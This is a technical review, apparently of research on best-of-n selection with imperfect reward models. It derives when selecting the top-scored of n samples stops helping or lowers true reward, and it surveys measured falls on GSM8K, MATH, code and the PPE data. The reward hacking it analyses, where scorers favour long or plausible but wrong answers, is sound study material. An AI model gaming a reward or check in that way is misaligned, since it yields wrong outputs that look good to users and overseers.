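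Dependence between true reward and error can be far more harmful than this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true reward, but a slightly thicker tail for worse responses. The highest scores then come from worse and worse responses, and expected true reward falls to minus infinity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption and classifies how strong the effect can be.

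Kwa and Thomas replied to the objection by arguing that failure is more surprising when error is independent of true reward. Earlier work had shown that optimizing one goal can damage a conflicting one. Independent error involves no such conflict, but it can still cancel the benefit of selection if its tail is heavy enough.

This is a good defense of the heavy-tailed theorem, which shows that selection can fail even without manipulation or conflicting goals. But it doesn't make the light-tailed theorem reassuring, because that theorem's guarantee can disappear once the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues accept that error and quality don't seem to be independent in practice. They suggest this dependence as the most likely reason Gao and colleagues measured a decline in true reward, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

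## Scores that vary more among bad responses than among good ones

So far, the guarantee that best-of-n never does worse than a single draw has depended on the assumption that the scorer's error has the same distribution whatever the true reward. A scorer could easily violate this assumption. Wrong solutions to a mathematics problem range from obvious nonsense to a polished argument with one false step, so a reward model may score them less consistently than correct ones. Yano and colleagues often found this pattern in real reward models.

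### Why the widest spread wins

In the earlier example, 20 per cent of answers are correct. Scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 for wrong ones. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is correct, first when wrong answers' scores also have a standard deviation of 1, as before, and then when they have a standard deviation of 1.5.

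| Score | Equal spreads | Wrong answers' spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 32% |
| 2 | 53% | 36% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The errors are normal in both columns, so heavy tails play no part in this reversal. To see where it comes from, let responses with true reward r have normally distributed scores with mean r and standard deviation σ(r). Up to a constant, the log density of such a response at score s is

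−s²/(2σ(r)²) + s·r/σ(r)² − r²/(2σ(r)²) − log σ(r).

If σ is the same for every r, the first term is the same too, and the second term favors higher rewards as s grows. If σ varies, the first term outweighs the second when s is large, because it grows like s² while the effect of reward grows only like s. At a score of 10, the first term is −50 for a correct answer and −22 for a wrong one. The second term adds only 10 for the correct answer, which is much less than the difference of 28.

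Gui and colleagues generalize this. Suppose true reward is bounded and σ(r) is continuous, with a single maximum at a reward level r_σ that the base policy produces. As s grows, responses whose spread is below the maximum by any fixed amount lose weight relative to responses near r_σ by a factor of roughly e^(−c·s²), with c > 0. Only responses near r_σ remain at extreme scores, so V(n) tends to r_σ. If r_σ is below the average true reward, best-of-n eventually does worse than a single draw. The earlier proof that V(n) never falls below V(1) fails here because a higher true reward no longer raises the whole distribution of scores.

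If the best responses have the widest spread, the same result implies that V(n) tends to the highest reward. When two reward levels tie for the widest spread, the s² terms cancel and V(n) tends to the higher of the two. This explains the last row of the phase map, where the error was proportional to true reward and V(n) always rose. The rewards in that row ran from −√3 to √3, so the best and worst responses had equally wide errors. If the rewards had run from −2 to 1, the worst responses would have had the widest errors, and V(n) would have tended to −2.

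### A synthetic test

Gui and colleagues simulated this case with the same rewards, correlations and values of n as in the phase map. They made the error's standard deviation proportional to e^(R/√3) in six settings, one for each correlation. In six others, they made it proportional to e^(−R/√3), so it was about 7.4 times as large for the worst responses as for the best.

When good responses had the wider errors, V(n) was highest at n = 512 in all six settings. When bad responses had them, V(n) fell in four:

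| Correlation of S and R | Result when bad responses have wider errors |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | peak at n = 4, then a drop of 1.939 |
| 0.6 | peak at n = 6, then a confirmed drop |
| 0.7 | peak at n = 12, then a confirmed drop |
| 0.8 | peak at n = 32, then a drop of 0.600 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | no confirmed drop by n = 512 |

Since no reward exceeds 1.732, a drop of 1.939 puts V(512) below −0.2, which is worse than a random response. At a correlation of 0.8, the scorer ranked 82.8 per cent of pairs correctly, yet going from 32 to 512 samples lowered true reward by 0.6 standard deviations. The general result implies that V(n) tends to −√3 in all six settings, including the two that showed no fall.

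### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

For right-or-wrong answers, we can drop the additive error altogether and give correct and wrong answers any two score distributions, as Yano and colleagues do in their contest between the two highest scores. Let p be the share of correct answers, f_c the density of their scores, and F the distribution function of all scores together. A particular answer is correct, scores s and beats the other n−1 with density p·f_c(s)·F(s)^(n−1). Any of the n answers could be the winner, so

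V(n) = ∫ n·p·f_c(s)·F(s)^(n−1) ds.

The earlier rule that a second sample helps exactly when P is above one half has a short proof. (P is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one.) Two samples are both correct with probability p², and best-of-2 then succeeds. With probability 2p(1−p) exactly one is correct, and best-of-2 succeeds with probability P. Therefore

V(2) − V(1) = p² + 2p(1−p)P − p = p(1−p)(2P − 1).

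If ties occur and the system breaks them at random, the formula still holds as long as P counts each tie as half a win. For normal scores with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w,

P = Φ((μ_c − μ_w)/√(σ_c² + σ_w²)),

so the second sample helps whenever correct answers have the higher mean, however different the spreads are.

### What happens at large n

Among n samples, about np are correct and n(1−p) are wrong. The actual counts differ from these by an amount of order √n. Yano and colleagues prove that this variation can be ignored at large n if the chance of success changes smoothly with the number of correct answers.

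Extreme-value theory then describes the two maxima. For most standard distributions, the highest of m scores behaves like b(m) + a(m)·Z, where b(m) is its typical value, a(m) is the size of its random variation, and Z has a fixed distribution. That distribution is of the Gumbel type for light tails such as the normal, Fréchet for power laws, and Weibull for many scores with a ceiling. Best-of-n picks a correct answer when

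b_c + a_c·Z_c > b_w + a_w·Z_w.

As the size of the gap b_c − b_w becomes large compared with both random variations, accuracy tends to 100 per cent if the gap is positive and to zero if it is negative. If the gap and the variations stay comparable, accuracy can settle in between.

For normal scores, b(m) is about μ + σ√(2 log m) and a(m) is about σ/√(2 log m). The gap is therefore roughly

(μ_c − μ_w) + (σ_c − σ_w)·√(2 log n),

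while the random variation shrinks. The wider distribution wins at large n. If the spreads are equal, the higher mean wins, and if the means are equal as well, the scorer is useless and accuracy stays at p.

Gui and colleagues reach a similar ordering by comparing the two densities at high scores. The class with the heavier kind of tail dominates there. If both tails are of the same kind, the class with the larger scale dominates, and a shift in the mean matters only if the scales also match. Their rule covers tails that fall like e^(−a·s^β). Power laws with equal indices behave differently. The ratio of their densities tends to a constant, so accuracy levels off instead of going to 0 or 100 per cent.

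### Four phases

Combining the effect of the second sample with the limit gives four phases, which the table lists with the normal distributions that produce them.

| Second sample | Accuracy at very large n | Normal scores | Shape of V(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps | 100% | correct: higher mean, wider spread | rises throughout |
| helps | 0% | correct: higher mean, narrower spread | rises, then falls |
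| hurts | 100% | correct: lower mean, wider spread | falls, then rises |
| hurts | 0% | correct: lower mean, narrower spread | falls throughout |

Yano and colleagues present the shapes as typical behavior, but they always hold when scores are normal. The log of the density ratio f_c/f_w is then quadratic in s, so the calibration curve changes direction at most once, and V(n) can't change direction more often than the curve does. The first step and the limit of V(n) therefore determine its shape.

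This does not hold for other distributions. If the chance of being correct follows the earlier calibration curve u − u^10 + u^100, accuracy rises with the second sample and tends to 100 per cent as n grows, as in the first phase, but it falls between n = 4 and n = 26.

### The crossover n*

In the second phase, correct answers are better on average but wrong answers vary more. Yano and colleagues estimate where the balance shifts by setting the two typical maxima equal:

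μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the mean scores of correct and wrong answers are 1 apart and the correct answers' scores have a spread of 1, n* is about 7 when the wrong answers' spread is 1.5, 259 when it is 1.3, and 268,000 when it is 1.2. A small error in estimating the spreads can therefore change n* by orders of magnitude.

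Yano and colleagues warn that n*, the n at which the highest-scored wrong answer catches up with the highest-scored correct one, isn't exactly the best n. The two can differ greatly. The next table compares n* with the best n, found by numerically integrating the formula for V(n), when half of all answers are correct.

| Wrong answers' spread | P | n* | Accuracy at n* | Best n | Accuracy at best n |
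|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 7 | 64% | 5 | 65% |
| 1.3 | 0.73 | 259 | 64% | 15 | 71% |
| 1.2 | 0.74 | 268,000 | 62% | about 100 | 78% |

There are two reasons for the gap. First, the formula estimates the crossover, which comes after the peak. At the crossover the two maxima are level and each side wins about half the time, so when p is one half, selection no longer helps. In the first row, accuracy is back at 50 per cent by n = 64. Second, √(2 log n) overstates the typical maximum of n normal draws, so the formula puts the crossover too early. These two errors nearly cancel in the first row, but not in the other two.

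The third reason is that the formula leaves out p. Yano and colleagues also give an equation that uses np correct and n(1−p) wrong answers, but it may have no solution. If p is 0.2 and the spread of the wrong answers' scores is 1.5, the best wrong answer typically scores higher than the best correct one at every n for which the equation makes sense. A second sample still raises accuracy from 20 to 27 per cent.

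They report that n* agreed well with the best n in simulations with normal scores and p between 0.05 and 0.5. The table shows that this agreement doesn't extend to all normal distributions. If the spreads are close, their stopping rule, which is based on n*, would stop far too late.

The peak of the calibration curve gives a better estimate. For normal scores with σ_w above σ_c, the chance of being correct is highest at the score

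(μ_c·σ_w² − μ_w·σ_c²)/(σ_w² − σ_c²),

which is 1.80, 2.45 and 3.27 in the three rows. Because an extra sample is most sensitive to the curve at rank n/(n+1), Gui and colleagues suggest looking for the turn near n = u/(1−u), where u is the rank at which the curve turns. This gives 5, 18 and 135 samples, against exact values of 5, 15 and about 100.

### How fast a good scorer approaches 100 per cent

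If each sample solves a given problem with probability p, a perfect scorer fails on that problem with probability (1−p)^n, which falls exponentially with n. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a paper on repeated sampling, calls a perfect scorer's success rate "coverage".

An imperfect scorer can also approach 100 per cent, but it usually does so more slowly. Suppose scores are normal and correct answers have the wider spread. The best correct score is about σ_c√(2 log n) above its mean. If we ignore the means for the moment, the share of wrong answers that score higher is about

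exp(−(σ_c/σ_w)²·log n) = n^(−(σ_c/σ_w)²).

There are about n(1−p) wrong answers, so the expected number that beat the best correct one, and with it the failure rate, shrinks roughly like

n^(−((σ_c/σ_w)² − 1)).

Yano and colleagues obtain this exponent in an appendix. The full expression also contains slower factors that depend on p, log n and the difference in means. The extreme-value approximation in their main text gives a different exponent, 2(σ_c/σ_w − 1), because the maximum of normal draws converges slowly to its limiting form.

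If correct answers have 1.5 times the spread of wrong ones, the correct exponent is 1.25 and the approximate one is 1. Ignoring the factors that change more slowly with n, taking ten times as many samples cuts the failure rate about 18-fold. With a perfect scorer and p = 0.2, 13 extra samples cut it by about as much, whatever the starting n. As the two spreads become equal, the exponent shrinks to zero, leaving only the very slow improvement described earlier for independent normal error.

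The same counting argument applies to power-law scores. If the share of correct answers scoring above t falls like t^(−α) and the share of wrong ones falls like t^(−β), with β > α, the best correct score grows like n^(1/α). The number of wrong answers above it shrinks like n^(1 − β/α). With α = 2 and β = 4, doubling n halves the failure rate.

A power law in a benchmark average doesn't prove that the scorer is imperfect, because problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper on dividing computing time between generation and checking, shows that average coverage can also improve as a power law. Let p be the chance that one sample solves a given problem. If the density of p across problems is about c·p^(α−1) near zero, the average failure rate of a perfect scorer is about c·Γ(α)·n^(−α). If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1−p)^n is exactly 1/(n+1).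 The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with n, but at any n the average comes mostly from problems so hard that n samples haven't solved them.

### The verifier's ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard plot of a verifier's accuracy, shows both the effect of the second sample and the limit at large n. Suppose the verifier accepts every answer that scores above a threshold. T is the share of correct answers it accepts (the true positive rate), and X is the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false positive rate). The curve plots T against X as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. It starts at the origin, where the verifier accepts nothing, and ends where both rates are 1. If the scores don't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, the curve is the diagonal T = X.

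An answer at the threshold has proxy rank 1 − pT − (1−p)X, so the formula for accuracy becomes

V(n) = ∫ n·p·(1 − pT − (1−p)X)^(n−1) dT,

taken along the curve. For a given p, two verifiers with the same ROC curve on a problem therefore have the same accuracy at every n.

The area under the curve is P. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses this definition, with ties counted as half, when it evaluates verifiers. So the area determines whether the second sample helps, while the limit depends on the steepness of the curve at the origin. The slope at any point is f_c/f_w at that threshold, and if it tends to L at the origin, Bayes' rule gives a limiting accuracy of

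pL/(pL + 1 − p).

With p = 0.2, accuracy stays at 20 per cent if the slope is 1 and rises to 50 per cent if it is 4. Reaching 90 per cent requires a slope of 36. Dorner, Chen and colleagues also conclude that the slope near the origin determines the limit (*ROC-n-reroll*, 2025; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026).

The three scorers in the table of crossovers have almost the same area under the ROC curve, between 0.71 and 0.74, but very different best values of n. Each curve is above the diagonal except near the origin, where it dips below and its slope falls to zero. With a wrong-answer spread of 1.5, the curve is below the diagonal at false positive rates under 2.3 per cent. The threshold is 0.04 per cent for a spread of 1.3 and about 3 in ten million for 1.2. On a plot of the whole curve, the first dip would be barely visible and the other two would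 be invisible.

The curve near the origin also determines how fast accuracy approaches 100 per cent. If X shrinks like T^k near the origin, with k above 1, the failure rate falls like n^(1−k). The exponent k is β/α for power-law scores and, apart from the slower factors, (σ_c/σ_w)² for normal scores.

### Choosing by threshold instead

A verifier can also be used for rejection sampling, which draws answers one at a time and returns the first that scores above a fixed threshold. Accuracy is then pT/(pT + (1−p)X), and the average number of draws is 1/(pT + (1−p)X). Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the result through Youden's index, T − X. Rearranging their formula for the case without a limit on how far selection may move from the base policy, the gain over a single draw is

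p(1−p)(T − X)/(pT + (1−p)X).

Rejection sampling accepts every answer above the threshold equally, so unlike best-of-n, it doesn't favor the most extreme scores. In the example with p = 0.5 and a wrong-answer spread of 1.5, a threshold of 1.15 gives 66.5 per cent accuracy with three draws on average. Best-of-3 gives 63.6 per cent, and best-of-n doesn't exceed 65 per cent at any n. The comparison assumes the user already knows a good threshold.

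This fits a more general finding by Dorner and colleagues, who prove that rejection sampling outperforms best-of-n for the same amount of computing, and that the two methods reach the same accuracy with unlimited computing. To approach that limit, rejection sampling has to keep raising its threshold, so it ends up relying on the same few extreme scores as best-of-n.

They also prove that, for either method, results at small budgets generally can't predict results at large ones. A verifier that only accepts or rejects is a simple example. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that such a verifier's success rate at small n stays close to 1 − (1−pT)^n, the rate it would have if it never accepted a wrong answer. The shortfall is at most n times the false positive rate. Suppose 5 per cent of answers are correct (p) and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of them (T). At n = 16, the success rate is 52.1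 per cent with no false positives and 51.8 per cent with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. As n grows, the verifier with no false positives approaches 100 per cent, while the other can never exceed 97.9 per cent. Telling the two apart at n = 16 would require measuring a difference of a third of a percentage point.

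## What has been measured on real reward models

To measure V(n) for a real reward model, researchers need many responses to each prompt and a trusted measure of true reward. They can check the answers for mathematics and code, but for open-ended requests they usually use a second, stronger reward model in place of human judgment.

### The first curves

An early measurement comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the paper by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues that introduced GSM8K. They trained a verifier on solutions labelled by whether the final answer was right, then used it to rank up to 3,200 solutions to each test problem. Accuracy rose until about 400 solutions and then declined. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier. With 3,200 solutions, letting roughly the top 30 vote on the answer worked better than taking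 the top one.

Accuracy stayed well above that of a single solution, so the curve fits equally well with two of the earlier cases, heavy-tailed independent error and scores that vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones.

Collecting human ratings for open-ended responses at large n would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxies on most of these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and took the gold score as the true reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gain in gold score over a single draw closely followed

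d(α − βd),

with α and β fitted separately for each proxy. They proposed this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held at n = 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain returns to zero at d = α/β. Because n grows exponentially with d², small changes in the coefficients greatly change the n at which the curve peaks. A peak at d = 2 corresponds to about 147 samples, and a peak at d = 2.2 to about 343. With the peak at d = 2, best-of-n would fall back to the level of a single draw at about 24 million samples. As derived earlier for normal scores, a quality that bends downwards as the score rises produces nearly the same formula.

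Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything.

The gold model is a stand-in for human judgment. The experiment measures how far two neural networks disagree, so it can't detect a mistake that both make, and quality as people judge it might start to fall before the gold score does. The gold model may also score unusual responses too low when people would like them, in which case part of the measured fall doesn't reflect worse responses.

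Khalaf and colleagues used the same design with smaller models. The responses came from a dataset that Coste and colleagues built to study reward-model ensembles, in which a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 responses to each prompt. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. Khalaf and colleagues trained 32 proxies with 44 million parameters each, using four random seeds for every combination of dataset size (10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs) and label quality (clean, or with 25 per cent noise to imitate disagreement between human raters). Each proxy scored the responses to 800 prompts.

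They discuss proxies under which the gold score peaks, and proxies so bad that a single unselected response is best. The main text shows some of the runs trained on noisy labels, but it doesn't give the number of peaks or relate them to the amount of training data. So the experiment is evidence that ordinary training can produce a peak, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### A large fall on school mathematics

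Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference. Their main scorer was a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They tested it on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500 problems and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
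|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

With two small reward models from the Skywork series, performance on GSM8K also rose and then fell as n increased. The falls for the main scorer are large compared with the reported uncertainty, which is at most 1.2 percentage points for any figure in the table.

On BigBench-Hard, when Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model and chose the response that a separate network rated most typical, accuracy at n = 512 was 22.1 per cent. The reward model was therefore picking wrong answers from samples that often contained correct ones. If a single draw is right more than 1.7 per cent of the time, which seems very likely, the reward model fails the earlier test for errors that are independent of correctness. The result looks more like the case in which wrong answers dominate the top scores.

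One of their examples suggests what the scorer rewarded. In this math problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The response that ranked first out of 1,000 gives a long step-by-step explanation but halves David's amount instead of Sarah's. A short, correct solution to another problem ranked 976th. The long response also lacks the answer line the prompt asked for. If the automatic check misses correct answers in the wrong format, part of the measured fall comes from formatting rather than bad mathematics.

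### Sixty-five pairings of reward model and task

The widest survey is by Gui and colleagues, who reused a public collection of responses called PPE. Four language models had written 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts per task. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and following instructions (IFEval). Thirteen reward models scored the responses, which gives 65 pairings of reward model and task. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

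For each pairing, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scored responses with the average accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate than average in six pairings, all on Python programs. In the table, rank accuracy is the share of comparisons in which a correct program outscores a wrong one, and the last column is the loss from the best n to n = 32.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Top four against average | Best n | Loss by n = 32 |
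|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

The best n is 2 where rank accuracy is above one half and 1 where it is below, which agrees with the rule for the second sample. Of the 65 pairings, only Eurus has a statistically confirmed fall after a peak (95 per cent interval 1.8 to 10.0 points).

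Gui and colleagues name three reward models, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, for which even picking the better-scored of two samples lowers true reward. InternLM2-1.8B follows the same pattern, but its result didn't remain significant after correction for the number of tests. Independent error can't explain any curve that falls below V(1). Large models can have this problem too, since Nemotron, at 340 billion parameters, is by far the largest in the survey.

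The wrong programs at the top of the ranking were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function. They also more often had explanatory text around the code, and less often included examples or tests. These are only correlations, but when a scorer simply ranked longer answers higher, the top of its ranking was harmful on all five tasks.

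The results depended as much on the language model that wrote the programs as on the reward model that scored them. Among programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the four that Eurus scored highest were 13.0 points better than average. Among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were 12.7 points worse than average, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points between its peak and n = 32. For the other five reward models in the table, the difference from average was also positive with some language models and negative with others. A safe n found for one base policy may therefore be harmful for another, even with the same scorer and task.

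### Taking the question away

In a more controlled experiment, Gui and colleagues kept the responses fixed and changed only the reward model's input. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem, and the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored each answer with and without the question.

| What the reward model read | Rank accuracy | Top 1% against average | Peak | Fall by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
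| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 points, significant |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 points, not significant |
| A different question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 point, not significant |

Between the first two rows, the peak moves from 64 samples to 4 when the reward model is not given the question. In the third row the reward model is not given the question either, but true reward hardly falls. This contradicts the simple explanation that the peak comes earlier because a reward model without the question falls back on superficial features.

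Reward models for chat are built to score a user's message followed by an assistant's reply. The answer-only test put the solution in place of the user's message, while the placeholder kept the usual order, so the unfamiliar format explains at least part of the difference. A preference for long answers does not explain it, because the highest-scored answers in the answer-only test were shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to contain a marked final answer.

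The scorer in the last row and the answer-only test are a real example of two scorers that have almost the same rank accuracy overall but differ at the top. The last-row scorer's top 1 per cent is better than average, while the answer-only test's is worse.

The full experiment had 16 conditions: four reward models, two sets of problems (MATH-500 and GSM8K), and scoring with or without the question. The only confirmed fall was in the answer-only Tulu test on MATH-500. The others look like the levelling-off or slowly rising cases, at least up to n = 256.

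### Ten thousand responses per problem

Yano and colleagues could study much larger values of n. They used six recent reward models to score the responses published with *Large Language Monkeys*, 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming contests.

Averaged over all the problems, accuracy kept rising with n. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen3 reward model, it rose from 33.5 per cent at n = 32 to 39.5 per cent at n = 8,192. With three other reward models, it rose by between 3 and 5 points over the same range. These gains are small for 256 times as many samples.

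Yano and colleagues report score statistics for six reward models in three settings, which makes 18 cases. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both were true of 71 per cent of individual problems. If the scores were normally distributed, accuracy on all of those problems would rise and then fall as n increased.

This need not happen at practical values of n, for two reasons. First, the crossover can occur at a very large n. With the reported averages for the smallest Skywork model, the formula for n* gives a few hundred samples on GSM8K, but more than 10^25 on MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B, where the two spreads are nearly equal. Second, low scores raise the variance as much as high ones do. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers have a longer left tail than right tail for all six reward models, so much of their extra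 variance comes from answers with very low scores, which best-of-n would never return.

Yano and colleagues also report accuracy for only those cases in which reward hacking occurs. With the smallest Skywork model, it falls from 16.3 per cent at n = 256 to 3.7 per cent at n = 8,192. But the size of the pool can produce most of this drop. If we draw 8,192 of 10,000 responses without replacement, we include the pool's highest-scored response 82 per cent of the time, and best-of-n then returns it. A problem whose top response happens to be wrong will therefore look like reward hacking, even if a new pool would have a correct response at the top.

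We can test this explanation with a calculation that isn't in the paper. It assumes that the top response in every pool of the subset is wrong, and that when the n samples don't include that response, best-of-n is right 17 per cent of the time for any n.

| n | Measured accuracy | One wrong top response per pool |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| 1,024 | 15.1% | 15.3% |
| 2,048 | 13.3% | 13.5% |
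| 4,096 | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| 8,192 | 3.7% | 3.1% |

The match is close, and two of the other three reward models with published figures show a similar pattern. For the third, the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, accuracy on the subset falls only to 17.9 per cent. Some of these problems may have a real turning point, but they were chosen because accuracy fell on them, so we can't use them to estimate how large the falls would be in new samples. The average over all the problems, which doesn't have this bias, rises.

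### How heavy are the tails?

If a reward model's error is heavy-tailed and independent of a bounded true reward, true reward must eventually fall as n grows, so several researchers have tried to measure the tails of reward models. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues adapted a search method that changes a text token by token to raise its score. The scores they found were consistent with light tails.

The results from Yano and colleagues mostly support the same conclusion. They fitted several families of curves to the scores for each MATH problem answered by Pythia-12B and checked each fit with a standard test. The table gives the share of problems on which each family passed this test on the scores of wrong answers.

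| Reward model | Normal | Student-t | Skewed normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 48% | 67% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 27% | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 20% | 21% | 55% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 9% | 9% | 41% |

A normal curve often fits the scores poorly. Allowing heavy tails on both sides barely improves the fit, but allowing one side to be longer than the other improves it a lot, so the main departure from normal seems to be skew. This kind of test depends mostly on the bulk of the scores, though, and could miss a heavy-tailed component in one response out of several thousand.

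*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is, then selects aggressively when it looks light and more cautiously when it looks heavy. It uses the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k largest scores by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail is a power law with index ν, this average is close to 1/ν.

The estimator can indicate a heavy tail where none exists. For the top 1 per cent of a large standard normal sample, it gives about 0.13, which corresponds to a power law with an index of 7.7. Adding 5 to every score raises the apparent index above 20, although best-of-n would still choose the same responses. The estimate therefore depends on how the scores are normalized and how many of them count as the tail. A low index from a few dozen responses is weak evidence of a heavy tail.

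Even a perfect estimate of the score tail isn't enough to determine whether V(n) rises or falls. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and a second scorer gives correct answers the scores that the first gives wrong answers, and vice versa. Both scorers produce the same distribution of scores, but if the first has accuracy V(n), the second has accuracy 1 − V(n), so one can rise to 100 per cent while the other falls to zero.

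The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found don't conflict with the falls in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. A light-tailed scorer can still give its highest scores to bad responses, either because the relation between score and true reward bends or because scores vary more among bad responses. In the PPE data, the spread of the top scores didn't identify the pairings where a limit on n would help. It predicted them worse than chance, though not significantly.

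### Why some studies find falls and others hardly any

The experiments differ in what they compare, how far they go and what they count.

| Experiment | True reward | Largest n or pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | gold model | 60,000 | fitted curves peak |
| Khalaf and colleagues | gold model | 12,600 | peaks under some proxies |
| Yu and colleagues | correct answer | 512 | falls on all three benchmarks |
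| Gui and colleagues, PPE | correct answer | 32 | one confirmed peak and fall in 65 |
| Gui and colleagues, controlled test | correct answer | 256 | one confirmed fall in 16 |
| Yano and colleagues | correct answer | 8,192 | average rises, some problems fall |

The number of reward hacking cases found depends heavily on **how a fall is defined**. In the controlled test by Gui and colleagues, accuracy peaked before n = 256 in 13 of the 16 conditions. All 13 would count as reward hacking if any drop after the peak were enough. Gui and colleagues required the drop to be larger than sampling noise could explain, and only one condition met that requirement.

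**The range of n** limits what an experiment can find. With 32 samples, the chosen sample comes from the top 1 per cent of scores only 28 per cent of the time, but with 512 samples it almost always does. The PPE survey could therefore miss defects that would be serious at n = 512. But a small n isn't the only reason a test may find no decline, because among the tests with checkable answers, the one that used the largest n had an average that was still rising at n = 8,192.

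**The strength of the scorer** probably explains more. The studies with gold models deliberately use proxies weaker than the gold model, in one case a proxy with 44 million parameters and a quarter of its training labels corrupted. Yano and colleagues chose reward models that were among the best on a public ranking. On GSM8K, the OpenAssistant scorer lost 7.7 points by n = 512, while none of the four newer reward models in the controlled test lost as much as 1 point by n = 256 when it was given the question. The two experiments also used different language models, so the scorer may not account for the whole difference.

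Averaging across language models can also hide falls in true reward. The pooled result for Eurus combines a strong benefit on programs written by one model with serious harm on programs written by another.

Researchers also choose their examples for different purposes. Yu and colleagues wanted to test a remedy for reward hacking, and they describe the OpenAssistant model as a strong baseline for demonstrating the problem. Gui and colleagues took all 13 reward models from a benchmark that others had built for general evaluation. Their low count of failures is the better guide to how often reward models of that generation failed within 32 samples, but on code the top of the ranking was harmful for nearly half of the 13.

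## Estimating the turning point from labelled samples

To find the turning point for a particular reward model, a user needs responses with known true rewards. For each of many prompts, the user samples K responses from the base policy, scores them with the reward model, and gets their true rewards from an answer checker or a trusted judge. The user can then estimate V(n) from this pool for every n from 1 to K.

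### The exact estimator

Sort the K responses to one prompt from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let r_j be the true reward of the j-th. Now pick n of the K at random, without replacement, and return the one with the highest score. There are C(K, n) possible picks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Response j wins if the pick contains it and the other n−1 responses all come from the j−1 below it, which is true of C(j−1, n−1) picks. The average true reward of the winner over all picks is therefore

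V̂(n) = Σ r_j · C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n), summing over j from n to K.

Any n of the K independent draws are also n independent draws, so the best-scored response in each subset of n has expected true reward V(n), and the estimate is unbiased. Gui and colleagues used this formula in their measurements on real reward models. Yano and colleagues instead drew n responses at random 1,000 times and averaged the results, which approaches the same value but adds some simulation noise.

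Suppose K = 5 and the true rewards, in ascending order of score, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Only the third and fourth responses are correct, so V̂(n) is the sum of their weights.

| n | Weight of 3rd response | Weight of 4th | Weight of 5th | V̂(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2/10 | 3/10 | 4/10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 | 0.4 |
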